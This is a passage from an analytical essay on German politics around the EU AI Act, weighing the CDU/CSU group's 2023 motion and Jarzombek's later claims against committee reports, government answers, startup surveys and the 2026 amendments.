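The group's case is weakest on the fundamental-rights assessment in Parliament's Article 29a, which it wanted to delete. The duty fell on the organisation using a high-risk system, so an employer that bought a startup's software would have had to carry out the assessment, not the startup. As a fallback, the group asked for a version that was practicable "for AI developers" and for an end to the six-week consultation of affected groups. But Parliament had already exempted SMEs from that consultation. They would still have had to do the assessment, and the paperwork might have put some customers off. Hacker had better objections,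 as he thought the assessment would be hard to put into practice and might duplicate the general risk assessment, and that fundamental rights mainly bind the state, not private companies.

The group overlooked a provision that would have helped startups. Parliament's Article 28a invalidated unfair terms that a company imposed on an SME or startup in a contract to supply parts of a high-risk system. In 2022 the group had asked for clearer limits on how far larger partners could shift responsibility onto small ones, but its 2023 motion does not mention Article 28a.

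In both motions, the group wanted educational systems to count as high-risk only if they determine access to schools and universities, which would exclude software that supports learning. This demand is close to Jarzombek's own work on education, but he did not raise it in his recorded remarks.

The group called its assessment of Parliament's position "mixed" and said that Parliament had improved on the Council's text in several ways. It welcomed the move towards rules for individual sectors, the greater attention to context when classifying high-risk systems and a shorter route from the sandbox to the market.

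### Why the committee recommended rejection

The digital committee recommended on 15 November 2023 that the Bundestag reject motion 20/7583. The SPD, Greens, FDP and Left voted against the motion, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. Three other committees voted the same way that day, among them the research committee. Governing parties seldom vote for opposition motions, so their reasons are more informative than the result. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) summarises them:

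- The SPD said the motion did not go far enough and that the government was already working for practical rules in the trilogue.
- The Greens considered it inconsistent to demand uniform enforcement while opposing a responsible authority at EU level. They also missed biometric mass surveillance and sustainability.
- The FDP thought many of the points important, but said that the previous government could have acted earlier and that civil rights received far too little attention.
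- The AfD supported some demands, such as avoiding more bureaucracy in Brussels, but found many others too abstract to judge.
- The Left objected to weaker protection of data, fundamental rights and the climate. It said that systems for placing job advertisements, which the group wanted to take off the high-risk list, had already shown risks of discrimination.

The Greens had a point about enforcement. Jarzombek's group had objected only to "large authorities" with sprawling structures, but it did not explain who else would oversee 27 national regulators. The Greens' complaint about sustainability was less accurate, because the motion does address the subject by asking for fewer environmental requirements, as the Left correctly said. The AfD's criticism fits the passages on risk management and documentation, but not the detailed scheme for foundation models.

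None of the five groups that declined to support the motion commented on that scheme, according to the committee's report. The CDU/CSU did raise the subject, citing press reports that the government itself was now resisting stricter rules for foundation models.

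## How the claims stand against the record

The CDU/CSU made two testable claims about the AI Act. The first was that quarrels within the coalition had reduced Germany's influence in Brussels, and the second was that the Act would burden small companies and hold back European AI. Jarzombek left the first almost entirely to his colleagues. He made the second in general terms in 2023 and repeated it in 2026 as a member of the government.

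### A government still making up its mind

In its motion of July 2023, the CDU/CSU group noted that the justice and economics ministries formally shared the lead, while the digital ministry was to conduct the negotiations in Brussels. This information is reliable because it came from the government's answer to one of the group's written questions. The group concluded that all three governing parties were at odds over AI and that this greatly reduced Germany's influence.

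The way responsibilities were divided among the ministries is not enough to establish that conclusion. The FDP held two of the three ministries, justice and digital, so the division did not simply follow party lines. Still, a negotiator who needs the consent of two other ministries before taking any new position will be slow.

The group also said that some of its members had twice written urgent letters to Volker Wissing, the FDP digital minister, with proposals for the Act. It did not name the members, so it is unclear whether Jarzombek signed. The letters show that the opposition had warned the government, but not that Wissing disagreed. The group acknowledged that since January 2023 he had publicly warned against relying mainly on bans.

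Its third piece of evidence was the vote of 6 December 2022, when Germany approved the Council's position but attached a declaration reserving further changes. Such a declaration may hide a dispute between ministries, or it may just mark points that a government wants to reopen later. The declaration did not delay the Council, which adopted its position unanimously. The result was also close to what the group wanted on one important point, generative AI. By the group's own account, the Council had largely kept it out of the Act and asked the Commission to study the matter first.

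The federal government's written answer to questions from the Left (Bundesregierung, 2023) supports the charge better than any of this. The economics ministry sent it on 25 August 2023, ten weeks after the trilogue began. The ministries were still working out a common position on whether developers of generative AI should disclose their use of copyrighted training data, and on how to treat emotion recognition. The government was also still examining Parliament's proposal on open-source software, the exemption from the high-risk category and the treatment of systems that could influence elections.

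The government did not consider foundation models high-risk, because they have no specific purpose. In its view, rules for generative AI had to be proportionate and must not make European developers delay their work, but it had not decided what those rules should be.

Some of this vagueness was probably tactical, since a government that publishes its line during negotiations weakens its bargaining position. The government also said that it was basing its negotiations on the Council's text and its own declaration, and that it took positions on new compromises at short notice. But the talks now included duties that Parliament had only just proposed, such as the copyright summary, and the Council's text offered little help with those.

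### The stand with France and Italy

Three months later the government did have a position on foundation models. Germany, France and Italy rejected statutory rules for them, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 21 November that there was no longer any prospect of a qualified majority for such rules in the Council. Parliament's negotiators objected and cancelled a meeting, while the Spanish presidency promised to keep working on an agreement. The dispute suggests that Germany was not "on the sidelines", as the group had described it in July.

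The joint stance went further than the CDU/CSU had asked. The group would have kept binding duties for very large developers, whereas the government now wanted no statutory duties for anyone's models. The two positions would have had much the same effect on a smaller company such as Aleph Alpha, but the government's was more lenient than the opposition's towards the largest American developers.

Germany, France and Italy did not get what they wanted. Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had advised the Bundestag's digital committee in May, welcomed this at a press briefing on 7 December. According to the transcript, the Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023), he thought the emerging compromise probably followed a Spanish proposal of 28 November, with light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Pressure from the three governments may have helped keep the lower tier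 light, but Spain might have proposed light duties anyway, and nothing in the public record settles the question.

Bad timing explains this defeat better than internal division does. Division is a poor explanation because a Green and a Free Democrat had defended the same line on this issue in the Bundestag, and Germany had two large allies. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing, was disappointed that, so close to the end, governments had reopened a matter she thought was settled. The German ministries could have agreed sooner, but they could hardly have fought in 2022 over rules that Parliament adopted in June 2023.

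The stance might not have helped small firms. Hacker called it a naive economic calculation. He said Germany and France each had a few promising model developers, but most European AI companies build on other people's models or use different technology, for instance to detect cancer. If model developers have no binding duties, these companies have to find and correct the faults instead, each repeating the same work. The CDU/CSU scheme had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

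Hacker suspected that the governments mainly wanted to show investors that Europe stood for more than regulation. He sympathised with that aim, but would have preferred subsidies and "safe harbours", technical rules that protect a company from legal trouble if it follows them. Wachter suspected heavy lobbying. Neither offered documents to support these suspicions.

### Second thoughts in January 2024

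The German government hesitated again after the December political agreement, and in late January its approval was still uncertain. At a second briefing, the Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), Hacker put the Act's chance of passing at 85%. He said Germany, France and Italy would need a fourth state to block it, and the obvious one was Hungary, which had already announced its opposition. He thought siding with Hungary would badly offend Germany's other partners.

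The next day the KI Bundesverband (2024), an industry association representing about 450 AI companies, urged caution and said it was following the debate about Germany's approval "with some astonishment". It disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but feared that the Act's failure could do more damage, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission might leave companies uncertain for months. It asked whether a political signal was worth that risk. Its position carries some weight because the association had a strong interest in lighter rules.

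Germany approved the text soon afterwards. After the Act entered into force, Wissing, the coalition's digital minister, told the German Press Agency (dpa) that he would have liked more innovation-friendly rules and that startups do not really want to employ lawyers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*. He accepted the result as a compromise, but his complaint was much the same as the opposition's.

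The group was therefore right that the coalition wavered and was slow to agree, but the group did not show that this kept Germany from getting a particular rule. Showing that would require naming a provision on which other governments were ready to follow Germany but Germany had nothing to propose.

### What startups and investors expected

Some evidence on the second claim comes from a survey of 113 AI startups in the EU and a group of venture capital investors. The KI Bundesverband published it while the Act was still a draft. Half of the startups believed the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16%, or about 18 companies, were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Of the investors, 73% expected European AI startups to become less competitive.

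All of these are forecasts, and both the respondents and the association had a direct interest in the outcome. The published summary omits how the companies were chosen and how many investors took part, so 73% could represent a small number of people. Companies that consider moving may not do so. A company that left would still have to comply with the Act to serve European customers, because the law covers AI used in the EU wherever its developer is based, as Hacker pointed out in January 2024.

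The survey's finding on classification is more useful. Between 33% and 50% of the startups' systems would have counted as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. The figures are not strictly comparable if the Commission was estimating a share of all AI systems, since startups may well cluster in fields such as health and hiring. The startups were also classifying their systems under a draft, and the final Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks. But even if the true share was well below a third, the Commission had probably underestimated how many startups would face the obligations for high-risk systems.

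The association made one argument that does not depend on the percentages. It said that exceptions for SMEs do little for startups, because a startup intends to outgrow them and must plan for full compliance from the start to avoid redoing the work later. Jarzombek had drawn a similar distinction between startups and the Mittelstand. The argument is persuasive for a company that grows quickly, though most startups would still welcome a simpler form in their first years.

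### Who can afford the rules

The cost of compliance depends heavily on the kind of company. At the briefing in December 2023, Hacker cited a study by the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The organisation estimated that developing a top foundation model would cost about 60 million euros and that complying with rules like Parliament's would cost about 1% of that, or some 600,000 euros. Hacker thought Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral could afford this, since serious developers already did most of what the rules required.

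This was also a forecast, made by an organisation that works on AI governance. It applied only to very large models, and one percent of a 60-million-euro project cannot be used to estimate what a small company pays to document software that ranks job applicants.

Hacker was much less reassuring about that company. In January 2024 he called the compliance costs a considerable hurdle for SMEs, especially in the high-risk areas. He said these were often the fields where Europe most needed AI, such as medicine and education. He also expected unnecessary bureaucracy where the Act overlapped with existing rules on medical devices, banking and insurance. Hacker wanted the Act to pass and had argued for stricter duties on large models, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its costs.

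Björn Ommer, a Munich computer scientist and co-inventor of the image generator Stable Diffusion, expected large companies to treat the Act as one more task for their legal departments, but thought small ones might find the uncertainty too risky. He repeated their fear, which he called somewhat polemical, that they would need more lawyers than developers. He welcomed the special provisions for SMEs but said the text did not explain how they would work. Asked whether the Act would harm European business and research, he said it was too early to tell.

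Later research has mostly confirmed that companies find the rules confusing. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, startups, associations and civil society groups. A policy brief with almost the same title, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), reports that overlap with the laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services causes particular difficulty, and that SMEs often struggle to work out which rules apply to them. The finding on overlap supports one of the CDU/CSU group's more specific demands, that the EU should avoid regulating the same product twice.

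*Zwischen regulatorischem Anspruch und praktischer Umsetzbarkeit* (Folschweiller, 2026), a paper for the German cybersecurity research centre ATHENE, reports on a qualitative survey of startups about the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Interviews of this kind are good for finding out where companies get stuck, but they cannot measure how much business the companies lose. In 2026, startups could also describe only their preparations for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

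Large corporations with more bargaining power have made the same complaint. According to junge Welt, a left-wing daily, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch tied the company's planned AI investments to changes in the Act. This was a threat made to win a concession, by a company with the legal department that a startup lacks. The same article cites a survey in which 65% of industrial companies in Germany said they already used AI in production, compared with 61% in the EU and 56% worldwide. If these figures are right, European industry is not behind in using AI, though they don't show whether it is behind in developing it.

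### Jarzombek's argument in office

Jarzombek's party was already seeking changes to the AI Act when he joined the government in May 2025. That March, Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025) reported that the CDU/CSU and SPD were discussing a more "innovation-friendly" revision in their coalition talks, and that German AI startups supported it.

In September 2026 Jarzombek criticised the AI Act again on the radio station WDR 5. According to a dpa report published by idowa (*Staatssekretär*, 2026), he said that Europe had concentrated too much on regulation and that the Act's very complicated rules had not brought AI developers to Europe. He also said that because Europe had no models as powerful as those of the United States and China, it was now something between a moderator and the playing field.

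He also blamed large companies for investing too little in European data centres, which he considered important for sovereignty. He wanted them to place orders immediately so that Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group and others would build the centres. He said the EU's plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, would not be enough because anything the state does is complicated and slow.

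His remark about the Act applies his 2023 argument about the GDPR to a new law. His position on who the customers should be has changed more. In opposition he wanted the state to be an early buyer, but in office he asked private industry to create the demand. He may have learned how slowly governments buy things, but the question he used to ask about federal contracts now applies to his own government.

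### Can the Act explain the gap?

If Jarzombek meant only that the Act has failed to attract developers, he has a point against those who promised that strict rules would be an advantage in themselves. But if he meant that the Act is the reason Europe lacks powerful models, the dates don't support this. According to Hacker, the figures that the CDU/CSU group used in 2023 to show how few foundation models came from Europe are for 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for foundation models took effect a year later. The high-risk duties, its most complicated part, still did not apply to anyone when Jarzombek spoke on the radio.

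A law can do harm before it applies, because investors anticipate it. The investors in the startup survey expected money to move away from high-risk applications, and partly out of Europe. This is the best argument for blaming the Act. It could be tested by comparing the funding of high-risk startups with that of other AI startups, in Europe and elsewhere, before and after the Commission's 2021 proposal. A survey of investors' expectations cannot replace that comparison.

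Money is a more obvious cause. Hacker said in December 2023, without naming a currency, that Aleph Alpha had just raised 500 million, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. He found it telling that Germany had not even managed to support the LEAM plan, which would have cost 200 to 300 million, a sum he called laughable in this league. He wanted a European counterpart to DARPA with a budget of several billion. This is close to Jarzombek's own explanation in 2023 for the size of American technology companies. Wachter also named money when asked what Europe needed.

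The Act also has little to do with data centres. It regulates AI systems and models, and the negotiators dropped nearly all its provisions on sustainability. According to Hacker, they kept a duty to provide information about the energy consumption of general-purpose models. Separate German rules govern how efficiently data centres use energy. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026), a critical report published in October, describes the government's plans to relax them. If regulation is slowing the construction of data centres, these rules are a more likely cause than the AI Act.

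### The changes of 2026

The EU has since given the critics part of what they wanted. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to weaken some of the Act's duties for industry and to postpone the high-risk duties, according to *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver and Glismann, 2026). The agreement shows that a majority of governments and of the European Parliament had come to accept the complaints about the burden. It does not confirm the forecasts of harm, because lawmakers acted before anyone could measure the cost of full compliance.

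The delay is useful to a startup only if the startup gets something done in the meantime. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has mainly gained time. If she is right, Jarzombek's description of the rules as very complicated still holds after the reform.

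Germany itself was responsible for part of the remaining uncertainty. The Act applies directly as an EU regulation, but it required each member state to choose supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the government's implementing bill for 11 June 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The old coalition had broken up in November 2024, and the new government had been in office for three months when the deadline passed, so both governments share the blame for the delay.

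In October 2025, the German startup association (Startup-Verband) welcomed the aim of the German draft law implementing the AI Act, which it described as a clear, practical and innovation-friendly framework, in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. A national law cannot shorten the Act's list of duties, though it can make it easier for a company to find the right authority and get an answer from it.
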